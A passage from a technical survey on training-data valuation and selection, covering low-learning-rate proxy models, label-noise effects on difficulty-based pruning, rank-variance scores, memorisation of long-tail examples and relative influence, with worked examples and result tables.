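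With standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the proxy rankings and those from GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) was below 0.75. With learning rates below $10^{-4}$, it was above 0.92 for all three types of proxy. When GPT2-Small was trained at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.95 with that of a one-billion-parameter model. Among the few recipes ranked highest by a proxy trained at a standard learning rate, even the best could have a validation loss more than 0.25 above that of the best recipe available.

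A proxy model trained with a very low learning rate learns too slowly to be a good model, but it only has to compare data sets. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of network, that a wide enough model trained at a low enough rate ranks data sets in the same order as an infinitely wide one. For language models, they recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested models of up to a billion parameters that saw each text once, so the advice may not hold when training repeats the data.

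A very low learning rate also may not help with single points, because the proxy then mostly measures the first term, which is gradient similarity averaged over a data set. Li and colleagues found that gradient similarity can order single points very differently from influence functions, so a stable ranking could still be a poor guide to the effect of removing them.

### Scores that change during training

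A point's effect also depends on what the model has already learned. A line with slope 0 passes exactly through D, so a training step on D changes nothing. When the slope is between 0 and 1, a step on D lowers it and raises the validation loss. If the slope overshoots 1, a step on D reduces the validation loss by bringing the slope back towards 1.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that literature has more influence early in a language model's pretraining, while scientific and technical text becomes more influential later. The paper measures influence by how far an example moves the parameters toward their final values, so the result doesn't show which text lowers the validation loss at each stage.

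*OPUS* (2026) distinguishes static selection, which filters all the data before training, from dynamic selection, which scores candidates with the current model. RHO-LOSS, which subtracts a reference model's loss, is dynamic in this sense. MATES, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a middle course and rescores the data at intervals. *DAiSy* (2026), which presents a newer method for selecting data during training, describes the steps:

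1. Take a copy of the current model, train it for one step on a held-out document, and measure its loss on a set of target texts. Repeat this for 80,000 documents the first time and 20,000 at each later stage.
2. Train BERT-base, a small text model, to predict these results from the documents themselves.
3. Use BERT to score a new pool with five times as much text as the next stage needs, and keep a fifth of it, with some randomness in the choice.

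The second step makes this practical, because BERT can score millions of documents that are never tried on the main model. But the total compute can still be high. In one run with a 124-million-parameter model, training took 33.84 GPU-hours and the eight rounds of rescoring took another 42.94. BERT-base is about as large as that model, so with a much larger main model, scoring the pool would take a smaller share of the compute, though the trial steps would need more compute.

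Rescoring isn't always necessary. Zhang and colleagues scored fine-tuning data with GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning, and the earlier scores predicted the results of retraining slightly better (a correlation of 0.18 versus 0.16). Keeping the top 60% by either set of scores gave about the same validation loss, and both beat random selection. Fine-tuning may change a model too little to make the ranking outdated, whereas pretraining starts from random parameters.

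### Values for one model or for any model

Researchers disagree about whether dependence on the model is a defect. Those who favour model-aware selection argue that data are useful only through what a learner does with them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, point out that the model determines which training points can affect a prediction. In a nearest-neighbour classifier these are the closest points, and in a decision tree they are the points in the same leaf. The same point can therefore affect one model's prediction but not another's. On this view, A is harmful to the constant model, and a score that didn't reflect this would be wrong.

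DsDm, a method by Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, applies this argument by looking for the training subset of a given size that minimises the trained model's loss on a target task. There are too many subsets to try them all, so DsDm uses a datamodel, which predicts the loss as a sum of weights, one for each training point in the subset. It averages each point's weight over the target examples and keeps the points with the lowest averages. The chosen subset should give a low loss on the target task, provided that the sum approximates the true loss well.

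The scores no longer apply when the model changes, and they are hard for outsiders to check. A person whose payment depends on a company's model may not know its architecture. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, scores from the wrong architecture were nearly useless, even when the proxy model could learn from the target model's outputs.

Model-free values can be useful when no model exists yet. For example, a hospital that sells records needs a price before the buyer starts training, and several buyers may train different models on the same records. LAVA, a 2023 method by Just and colleagues, compares the training and validation data directly, using a Wasserstein distance that takes the labels into account.

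A simplified version can be computed for the four points. Every training point has to move to the single validation point at (2, 2), so the Wasserstein distance is the average distance to that point, 1.414. Removing D lowers it by 0.471, removing B raises it by the same amount, and removing A or C leaves it unchanged. The score therefore identifies D as the worst point without training a model. But C's score is zero, although C is the most valuable point in all three models. The distance doesn't measure C's value, which comes from counteracting D when a model is fitted.

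A model-free score also depends on which examples are counted as similar, and for photographs or text that choice can matter as much as the choice of model. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference*, consider buyers who compare samples from several vendors before buying. They object that earlier distance-based methods needed restrictive assumptions, such as a trusted broker with access to all the data or a particular pattern of contamination. They also argue that a valuation should lead to accurate predictions on the buyer's task, whether or not it preserves a distance-based ranking. When the vendors are people who label data, Nguyen and Nguyen's method trains a small model on each person's sample and estimates how well it would transfer to the buyer's validation set. The method values whole sources instead of single points and still depends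 on a model, though not the one the buyer will train.

The argument for model-aware scores is stronger when choosing data for a known model, because differences between models are part of what the score should measure. A price meant for several buyers could instead use values from several plausible models. In the four-point example, C is the most valuable point and D is harmful under all three models, so only the sign of A's value would be in dispute.

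## Wrong labels in the training and validation data

Even with a fixed model, scores depend on the labels, and most large datasets contain some wrong ones. Mislabeled training points rise to the top of a difficulty ranking, and errors in the validation labels can make harmful training points look helpful.

### Why a wrong label gets a high score

A model learns what most examples have in common before it memorises the exceptions. Suppose a partly trained two-class model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "cat" for a photograph of a cat. If the recorded label is "cat", the loss is 0.05. If someone recorded "dog" by mistake, the loss is 3.00. The size of the gradient is the model's error (0.05 for "cat", 0.95 for "dog") times a factor that doesn't depend on the label, so the wrong label makes the gradient 19 times as large.

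One way to find wrong labels is to check the points with the highest loss first, which *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) uses as a "simple but effective baseline". Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a training set and simulated an inspector who checked points in order and corrected the flipped labels. Over 40 repeats, the inspector repaired the data with fewer checks when the points were sorted by self-influence than when they were sorted by loss.

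The line through four points suggests why. D, the wrong record, has 1.4 times C's loss but 4.7 times C's self-influence, because including D pulls the line toward it and hides part of the error. In Zhu and Cangelosi's similar explanation, the model changes to fit a mislabelled example, whereas other data support a clean one.

Someone checking labels loses only a little time when a point near the top of the ranking turns out to be correct. But someone who keeps the highest-scoring points as the most informative ones also collects wrong labels and then trains the model on them.

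### Keeping the hardest quarter

Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, measured the damage from wrong labels on CIFAR-10. They gave a random 10% of the 50,000 training images a wrong label, trained three small proxy models on this data for 20 epochs, and averaged the models' EL2N scores, which measure the size of a model's error on each image. They then kept the highest-scoring quarter of the images and trained a larger network on it from scratch, for as many steps as on the full data. Test accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.8% for a network trained on a random quarter.

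If every wrong label ranked at the top, 5,000 of the 12,500 kept images (40%) would be mislabelled, and the rest would be unusually hard. Their difficulty explains little of the damage, since without label noise, training on the highest-EL2N quarter gave 83.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for a random quarter.

### AUROC and the contamination theorem

Horváth and colleagues also prove when this kind of selection must fail. Their result uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well a score detects label errors. The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled point in which the mislabelled point has the higher score. It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for random scores.

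Suppose someone keeps the highest-scoring fraction $a$ of the data. The theorem states that the kept subset is no cleaner than a random one if

$$\text{AUROC}\ge 1-a(1-a).$$

For a quarter of the data, the threshold is 0.8125.

The proof counts pairs of one wrongly labelled and one correctly labelled point. If 20 of 100 points have wrong labels, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and the AUROC is the share of them in which the wrongly labelled point ranks higher. Suppose the subset consists of the 25 highest-ranked points. A random subset of that size contains five wrong labels on average. A subset with exactly five also has 20 correct points and leaves out 15 wrong ones. Every kept point outranks every discarded one, so the correct point ranks higher in at least 20 × 15 = 300 pairs. That is 18.75% of the pairs, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.8125. The limit is lower for a cleaner subset.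 With four wrong labels, the correct point ranks higher in at least 21 × 16 = 336 pairs, which limits the AUROC to 0.79. Therefore, if the AUROC is 0.8125 or more, the subset can't be cleaner than the random average.

In general, let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong labels in the data and $c$ the share of all points that are both wrong and kept. Then

$$(a-c)(\varepsilon-c)\le(1-\text{AUROC})\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

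A random subset has $c=a\varepsilon$ on average, so the left side becomes $a(1-a)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The factor $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ cancels, so the threshold doesn't depend on how many labels are wrong. By the same argument, an AUROC of at most $a(1-a)$, or 0.1875 for $a=1/4$, guarantees that the subset has no more wrong labels than a random one has on average. Between the two thresholds, the AUROC alone doesn't determine whether the subset has more or fewer wrong labels than that.

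The theorem follows from counting alone and applies to any score, so its practical effect depends on the AUROC of real scores. Horváth and colleagues measured the AUROC after mislabelling the quarter of CIFAR-10 with the largest gradients under a separate model, a worst case for loss-based selection. The loss of one proxy had an AUROC of 0.929, and the average loss of three proxies had 0.976. Averaging over models, the usual remedy for noisy scores, makes the selected subset worse here because it ranks the wrong labels at the top more reliably. In the quarter with the highest EL2N scores, 87% of the labels were wrong, and the network trained on it reached 9.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

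Users normally don't know which labels are wrong, so they can't compute the AUROC exactly. Horváth and colleagues estimate it by treating a label as wrong if every proxy gives it a probability below one half. This flagged 23% of the images when 25% were mislabelled, and 88% of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimates ranked the scores correctly but were too favourable to some. One score had an estimated AUROC of 0.167, which would guarantee a subset with no higher a share of wrong labels than a random one, but its true value was 0.254.

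### Rank-variance scores

That score is one of two that Horváth and colleagues propose as replacements for the loss. Each proxy ranks all training points by loss, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. A mislabelled point should rank near 1 under every proxy, while a correctly labelled point near the boundary between two classes may be hard for one proxy and easy for another. Disagreement-regularized importance sampling (DR-IS) scores a point by the variance of its ranks across the proxies. The total rank variance (TRV) is $\bar\rho(1-\bar\rho)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the point's average rank.

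| Point | Ranks under three proxies | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| Near a class boundary | 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Mislabelled | 0.98, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| Mislabelled, but one proxy disagrees | 1.00, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.14 |

Keeping a quarter of CIFAR-10 required cutoffs of about 0.02 for DR-IS and 0.24 for TRV. At these cutoffs, both scores would keep the boundary point and drop the easy point and the typical mislabelled one. Only DR-IS would keep the last point. Nearly a quarter of the mislabelled images left the hardest fifth under exactly one proxy, and these images account for about two thirds of the difference in contamination between the two scores.

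The method needs ranks because losses vary too much among the hardest points. A point with losses of 8, 10 and 12 has a large variance in loss even if it is always among the hardest. When Horváth and colleagues used the variance of the losses instead, 53% of the kept labels were wrong, compared with 7% for ranks.

The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the training data kept. Targeted noise means wrong labels on the images with the largest gradients. The area under the margin (AUM) is the recorded label's logit minus the highest other logit, averaged over training. Keeping the points with the highest AUM means keeping easy ones.

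| Score | Correct labels | 10% random noise | 10% targeted noise | 25% targeted noise | Wrong labels kept, 25% targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 25% |
| EL2N | 83.6% | 27.5% | 46.3% | 9.4% | 87% |
| Forgetting count | 87.4% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 72.4% | 30% |
| AUM | 80.6% | 82.9% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| DR-IS | 87.3% | 86.0% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 7% |
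| TRV | 86.4% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 4% |

TRV beat random selection by 3.8 to 11.3 percentage points in these noisy settings and the corresponding ones on CIFAR-100. With correct labels, it lost 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 but gained 2.4 on CIFAR-100. Training the proxies added 2% to 4% to the computation.

Despite its name, TRV depends only on the average rank, so it keeps points of middling difficulty. It reached 83.1% under 25% targeted noise even with a single proxy, which gives no disagreement to measure. Avoiding both ends of the ranking therefore accounts for about three quarters of TRV's gain over random selection, and the other two proxies account for the rest. Marion and colleagues also got their best results from the middle of a perplexity ranking.

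### Sampling some points more often

The scores can also set how often each point is sampled during training. Horváth and colleagues gave rarely sampled points a larger weight, so the average update stayed the same as in ordinary training. Under 25% targeted noise, sampling by gradient norm picked mislabelled images 83% of the time, and accuracy ended at chance. Sampling by DR-IS raised accuracy from 74.9% to 84.5%. Across the noisy settings, networks trained with DR-IS ended up reproducing 8% to 17% of the wrong labels, compared with 56% to 97% in ordinary training. With correct labels, DR-IS lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

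Horváth and colleagues suspect that memorising a wrong label takes many exposures, so a few large steps have less effect than many small ones. But the number of visits can't be the whole explanation. When 25% of labels were wrong at random, sampling by gradient norm visited the wrong labels 2.5 times as often as ordinary training did, yet reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training.

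### Where the rank scores fail

TRV can't distinguish the hardest points from the easiest, so it works less well when most of the data is kept. Keeping the middle three quarters of a ranking discards roughly an eighth of the data from each end, so if a quarter of the labels are wrong, about half of the wrong labels remain even if they all rank at the top. In that setting, AUM gave 87.2% and TRV 84.2%.

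The rankings become meaningless if the proxies train long enough to memorise the wrong labels. In one run with eight proxies, 10% of the labels in the DR-IS quarter were wrong when the scores came from epoch 20, and 32% when they came from epoch 100. A random quarter would have had 25%. Horváth and colleagues give no rule for choosing the epoch on a new dataset, and they did not test the method at the scale of ImageNet.

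Human labeling errors differ from random flips because people confuse particular classes. CIFAR-10N has three human labels for each CIFAR-10 image. If the majority label is used, 9% of the labels are wrong. If a wrong label is used whenever at least one of the three is wrong, 40% are. Horváth and colleagues trained the proxies on both sets and recorded their predictions before training the final networks.

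| Score | Accuracy, 9% wrong | Accuracy, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| EL2N | 48.0% | 5.4% |
| AUM | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| DR-IS | 84.3% | 71.4% |
| TRV | 86.5% | 66.8% |

As they predicted, EL2N did worse than random selection on both sets and TRV did better. EL2N fell below chance on the second because the network learned the annotators' typical confusions. But the best score differs between the columns, so users would still need to know roughly how many labels are wrong. Food-101 is a set of food photographs whose labels are often ambiguous rather than plainly wrong. Keeping half of it by DR-IS only matched random selection, and TRV was 1.3 points worse.

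A model's labelling errors also follow a pattern. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) studies pruning when a model supplies most of the labels. On CIFAR-100, difficulty scores computed from these labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.655 with scores from the true labels, and 0.816 among the images the model labelled correctly. Severe random noise gave weaker correlations, so tests with randomly flipped labels may not predict how well pruning works with a model's labels.

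### Reversing the order

A simpler remedy is to discard the hardest points first, which avoided the collapse in accuracy that Freese and Theunissen saw with 30% wrong labels. They tested EL2N and forgetting counts on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points in ten clusters. For comparison, they used an oracle that removes the wrongly labelled points first and then the rest at random. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, discarding the points with the highest EL2N scores first did about as well as the oracle.

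Their plots of the rankings before and after the label changes help explain this. Points with unchanged labels mostly kept their relative positions, while points with wrong labels moved to the hard end. However, points that were already hard tended to look easier with a wrong label, possibly because the new label sometimes suited the model better than the true one.

Forgetting counts failed in this experiment but roughly matched random selection in the CIFAR-10 results of Horváth and colleagues. The difference may come from how points that the model never learns are counted. Freese and Theunissen give them an infinite count, as Toneva and colleagues did, which puts any mislabeled points among them at the top of the ranking. A program that only counts forgetting events would give them zero.

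With correct labels, the order of removal made little difference under moderate pruning on all three datasets. Under extreme pruning, keeping the supposedly least important points gave better models than keeping the most important ones, and random selection beat both. Freese and Theunissen attribute this to redundancy. An easy point may be unnecessary while many similar points remain, but pruning easy points first removes nearly all of them, whereas random selection leaves a few of each kind.

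Reversing the ranking therefore makes the model worse if the labels are mostly right. In the CIFAR-10 table above, keeping the easy quarter by AUM beat random selection by 5 points with 25% targeted noise, but did 7 points worse than random selection with correct labels. The AUM quarter had almost no wrong labels, but TRV gave a better model with 4% wrong labels, because the network learns too little from easy images alone.

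### Following the loss over time

A single loss value can't show whether a training point is hard or mislabelled, but the way the loss changes during training may. *Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each point's loss over recent epochs, usually 25, with the average loss on a small reference set of correctly labelled examples. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two sequences, so it depends on how the losses change, not on how high they are.

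For example, suppose the reference loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.6. A hard but correct point with losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2 has a correlation of 1 with the reference loss, while a mislabelled point with losses of 2.0, 2.5 and 2.1 has a correlation of −0.19. The correct point has the higher average loss, so ranking by loss would place it above the mislabelled point as a suspected error.

Qin and colleagues add this score to methods that choose points again at every epoch. One of these, InfoBatch, randomly skips some of the points with below-average loss and gives more weight to the others in that group. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100N, where people mislabelled 40% of the images. Training on all the data gave 56.1%. For InfoBatch, the percentage pruned is the share of training work saved.

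| Method | 30% pruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient norms (GraNd), chosen once | 40.2% | 25.8% | 14.7% |
| Random, chosen once | 53.3% | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| InfoBatch, ranking by loss | 56.1% | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| InfoBatch, ranking by alignment | 59.4% | 60.7% | 58.3% |

In the first row, a different score fails in the same way as EL2N, this time with human errors. Ranking by alignment beat using all the data, presumably because it skipped many wrong labels, and it did no worse when the labels were correct. On ImageNet with 20% artificial noise, the gain over InfoBatch was smaller, about 1.3 points on average.

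The clean reference set gives the alignment method extra information in this comparison, so Qin and colleagues also used the set to adjust InfoBatch's loss threshold, but this barely helped. A reference set of ten correctly labelled images was enough in most settings, because only the trend of their average loss matters.

Having some wrong labels in the reference set does little harm. In one test, accuracy was 56.8% with a clean reference set, 56.2% when 30% of its labels were wrong, and 53.7% when 40% were. A random sample of the noisy training data, with about the same share of errors, also gave 53.7%.

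### A wrong label in the validation set

Leave-one-out values and influence estimates depend on the validation labels more directly. In the four-point example, suppose someone recorded the validation point as (2, 0) instead of (2, 2). The training data and the fitted lines stay the same, but the validation loss is now $4w^2$, so a slope closer to zero gives a lower loss.

| Point | Value with the correct label, 2 | Value with the wrong label, 0 |
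|---|---|---|
| A | +0.080 | −0.067 |
| B | +0.377 | −0.279 |
| C | +1.184 | −0.644 |
| D | −1.138 | +3.129 |

The ranking reverses. D, the only wrong training record, becomes the most valuable point, and C becomes the most harmful. Exact retraining, with no randomness, doesn't help, because the values correctly measure performance on a wrong target.

A larger validation set reduces the effect of a single wrong label, but not of many labels that are wrong in the same direction. If many validation points lie at $x=2$ and some have the label 0, D's value becomes positive once 27% of the labels are wrong, and D becomes the most valuable point at 38%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If half of the labels are 0 and half are 4, every label is wrong, but all four values are the same as with correct labels because the average label is still 2.

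Random label flips in classification behave much like errors that cancel. With ten classes and 40% of validation labels flipped at random, a model with true accuracy $A$ has an expected measured accuracy of

$$0.6A+\frac{0.4}{9}(1-A)\approx0.04+0.56A.$$

The wrong labels in the validation set shrink every difference between models' scores by nearly half, but the better model still scores higher if the set is large enough. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models. Leave-one-out differences are harder to detect because they are tiny even before the wrong labels shrink them.

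The argument fails if the label errors depend on the image. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compares two classifiers on validation data in which 40% of the labels are wrong in this way. The first classifier scored 46.5% on the noisy labels and 65.8% on correct labels. The second scored 45.9% and 69.9%, so the worse classifier scored higher on the noisy labels.

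Training and validation labels often come from the same annotators, who make the same mistakes in both. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) tested methods that detect suspect training points and remove them. Filtering usually improved the final model when the removal threshold and other settings were chosen on a clean validation set, but gave no improvement over training on the unfiltered data when they were chosen on a noisy one. If a model repeats the annotators' mistakes, a validation set with the same mistakes counts those predictions as correct, so the validation score doesn't show the benefit of removing the mistakes from the training data.

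Many methods assume a clean validation set, but making one requires careful labelling by hand, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that people typically have only a noisy one. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) detects wrong labels by their harm to performance on clean validation data. *CAVA* (October 2026), a valuation method, follows LAVA in comparing the training data with a small clean set. These results, and those of Li and colleagues with 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, may be better than a user can expect with ordinary labels.

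### Noise in the validation inputs

Inaccurate validation inputs can distort Shapley values even when the validation labels are correct. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the validation inputs, as someone might do to protect privacy, and left the labels unchanged. They computed Shapley values for a classifier that uses the five nearest training points, on a synthetic dataset and six real ones covering topics such as speech and credit card defaults. As the noise increased, the values moved closer to zero and fewer of them were positive.

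The noise changes which training points are closest to each validation point. For a validation point near a class boundary, the new neighbours may belong to the other class, so positive and negative contributions partly cancel and the values shrink. For a validation point away from the boundary, the prediction usually stays the same, but different neighbours get credit for it. Shen and colleagues found that these points accounted for most of the fall in the number of positive values.

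They propose a correction that treats the two groups of validation points separately. It stretches each group's values back to their original spread, then shifts the total so that the original share of training points is positive. The corrected values were much closer to the original ones. However, the correction requires the spread and positive share from the noise-free validation set, and anyone who has that set could use it directly.

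The experiments mainly track the spread and sign of the values, so they provide less evidence about how the ranking changes. If all values shrank by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, and pruning a fixed share of the data would remove the same points. Changes of sign matter more to a buyer who pays only for points with positive values.

People with a stake in the scores could also cause such errors deliberately, by altering training labels or influencing the choice of validation data. The contamination theorem covers both accidental and deliberate label changes. Shen and colleagues warn that participants in data markets might manipulate validation procedures.

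## Unusual points that are correct

An atypical point is a correctly labelled training point that few others resemble. Its loss can be as high as that of a mislabelled point, so methods that remove mislabelled points can remove atypical ones too.

Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs. Its training set contains one photograph of a Xoloitzcuintli, a hairless breed, correctly labelled "dog", and hundreds of Labradors, one of them mislabelled "cat". Midway through training, the model gives each of these two labels a probability of 0.05, so both photographs have the same high loss and large gradients. The model fits both late, by memorising them. If either were left out of training, the model would still give that photograph's label a low probability, so both have high self-influence.

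Only comparison with the other photographs can distinguish a mislabelled photograph from an unusual one with a correct label. Hundreds of Labradors labelled "dog" contradict the one labelled "cat". But the data contains only one hairless dog, a Xoloitzcuintli, so no other photograph would contradict its label, whether "dog" or "cat". This makes a wrong label on it harder to detect.

### The long-tail argument

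Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate model has to memorise some points that look useless. In his theory, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed in particular settings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail, and some subpopulations appear only once in a sample of $n$ points.

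If a subpopulation with only one training example makes up about $1/n$ of all data, memorising that example lowers the model's error by roughly $1/n$, because similar cases will come up again. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the example gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best strategy is to memorise it in both. This applies even if the example might be mislabelled, as long as the recorded label is the most likely one. But in a common subpopulation, the other examples reveal the right label, and memorising a wrong one can do harm.

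Feldman calculates how much error a model adds by not fitting points that are the only ones of their kind, using a Zipf distribution in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and $n = 50{,}000$ training points, about 17% of the points are the only ones from their subpopulation. Each one that the model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the expected error. With ten classes, fitting none of them adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15%.

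The argument depends on most labels being correct. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists a low noise rate among the theory's assumptions and warns that memorising many errors may make the model worse.

### Measuring memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They define the memorisation of point $i$ as

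$$\text{mem}_i=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ included}]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ left out}],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and the probabilities are over random seeds. This is self-influence, with the chance of a correct answer in place of the loss. Replacing $(x_i,y_i)$ inside the brackets with a test example gives the influence of point $i$ on that example.

Measuring memorisation directly for 50,000 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. Every model contributes to the score of every point, as in Wang and Jia's Banzhaf estimator. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on any given image and 1,200 are not. If 95% of the models trained on the image classify it correctly, and 15% of the others do, its memorisation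 score is 0.80.

On balance, memorised ImageNet training images helped test accuracy more than random ones, although they included outliers and mislabelled images as well as rare, correctly labelled ones. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

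Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| Data | Pairs | Test images in a pair | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

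On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. This supports the idea that a single rare example can matter a lot for a few similar cases. However, the training images to remove were chosen using the same test images, so the drop could be smaller on a new test set. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs were below that level.

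The estimates agreed well between architectures of similar accuracy. Retraining only the last layer as a shortcut failed, finding 38 CIFAR-100 images with memorisation above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The fixed lower layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer had little effect.

Later work both extends and limits the argument. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, describe a case where memorisation is harmful. A model might recognise waterbirds by the water behind them and memorise the few photographed on land. Its training loss is then close to zero, so further training does little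 to teach it what the birds look like.

### Why the same points top many lists

Large gradients also make influence estimates less useful for explaining individual predictions, because the same outlier can rank first for different test points. The estimate is the test gradient times the parameter shift $H^{-1}g_i$, where $g_i$ is the training point's gradient. Suppose an outlier causes a shift of (10, 10) and two ordinary points cause shifts of (1, 0) and (0, 1). For test gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outlier scores 10 both times, while the higher-scoring ordinary point scores 1.

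In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The lists contained only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. For a classifier that identifies the language of surnames, the top six examples for the Russian name "Vasyukov" were all Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Bakai".

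Their remedy, relative influence, asks which point would change the test loss most if the parameters could move only a distance $\delta$. Changing a point's weight by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by $\epsilon\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$, so the largest allowed $\epsilon$ is $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$. The change in loss is $\epsilon$ times the influence $I_i$, so the ranking uses

$$\frac{|I_i|}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}.$$

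In the example above, the outlier's score falls to 0.71 and the matching ordinary point's score stays at 1. A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss instead, and divides the point's influence by the square root of its self-influence.

With the first version of relative influence, the CIFAR-10 lists contained 26,381 different images, with an average probability of 0.91. The top six names for "Vasyukov" all ended in "kov". To measure how much influence is lost by using relative influence, Barshan and colleagues removed the top training image for each of 100 MNIST test images and retrained a logistic regression. Removing the image chosen by ordinary influence raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for relative influence, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the image chosen by relative influence moved the parameters about a tenth as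 far.

### What normalising discards

Relative influence is a poor guide to which points to delete because it removes the size of each point's effect. In the example of a line fitted to four points, C's influence estimate was nine times A's. Dividing each point's estimate by the size of its parameter shift gives +4.267 for A, B and C, and −4.267 for D. The signs stay the same, but C no longer ranks above A, and D's harm looks no larger than A's benefit.

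*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) explains why mislabelled examples move down the list. In a model with one output, the size of the error multiplies both the influence and the parameter shift, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging a dataset may also want to see the high-loss points.

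Scaling every gradient to unit length is simpler but, like gradient similarity, ignores curvature. With the curvatures from the gradient-similarity example, 100 and 1, and a test gradient of (1, 1), a training point with gradient (100, 1) causes a shift of (1, 1) and has an influence of 2. A point with gradient (0, 1) has an influence of 1. Unit-length scaling changes these scores to 0.02 and 1, whereas relative influence gives 1.41 and 1. Unit-length scaling can also exaggerate the influence of very short texts, as Sindlinger and colleagues suspected in their Wikipedia experiment.

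### The information-loss criterion

Tailor and colleagues replace the change in loss with a change in uncertainty. For a test input, they score a set of training points by how much the entropy of the model's prediction rises when the set is missing. They treat the network as linear near its trained parameters and its outputs as normally distributed, so the score is

$$\frac12\ln\frac{v_{\text{without}}}{v_{\text{with}}},$$

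where $v$ is the variance of the prediction. The variance depends on the inputs and the assumed noise, but not on the labels.

For the four-point line, assume a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1 for the slope. The slope's variance is then $1/(1+\sum x^2)=1/31$ with all four points and $1/15$ without D, which gives D a score of 0.36. C scores 0.17, B 0.07 and A 0.02. D would still score 0.36 if someone corrected its label to 4. Like leverage, the criterion scores unusual inputs higher, and it can't show whether a point helps or harms.

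Tailor and colleagues tested the information-loss criterion on CIFAR-10 after adding a small trigger pattern to 1% of the training images and giving them wrong labels. For each test image with a trigger, they checked how many of the 50 matching training images each method ranked in its top 50. The information-loss criterion found all of them, influence functions with EK-FAC found 5.8%, and TRAK found 0.9%. But simply comparing the network's internal features found 98.5%, so much of the criterion's success may come from the triggers making these images resemble each other.

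The criterion did less well at choosing training data. A variant called information gain, which measures how much the chosen points alone reduce uncertainty, gave 35.3% accuracy with 1% of CIFAR-10, compared with 30.8% for random selection. The original criterion did much worse than information gain because it selects points whose removal disrupts a prediction.

### Who loses accuracy under pruning

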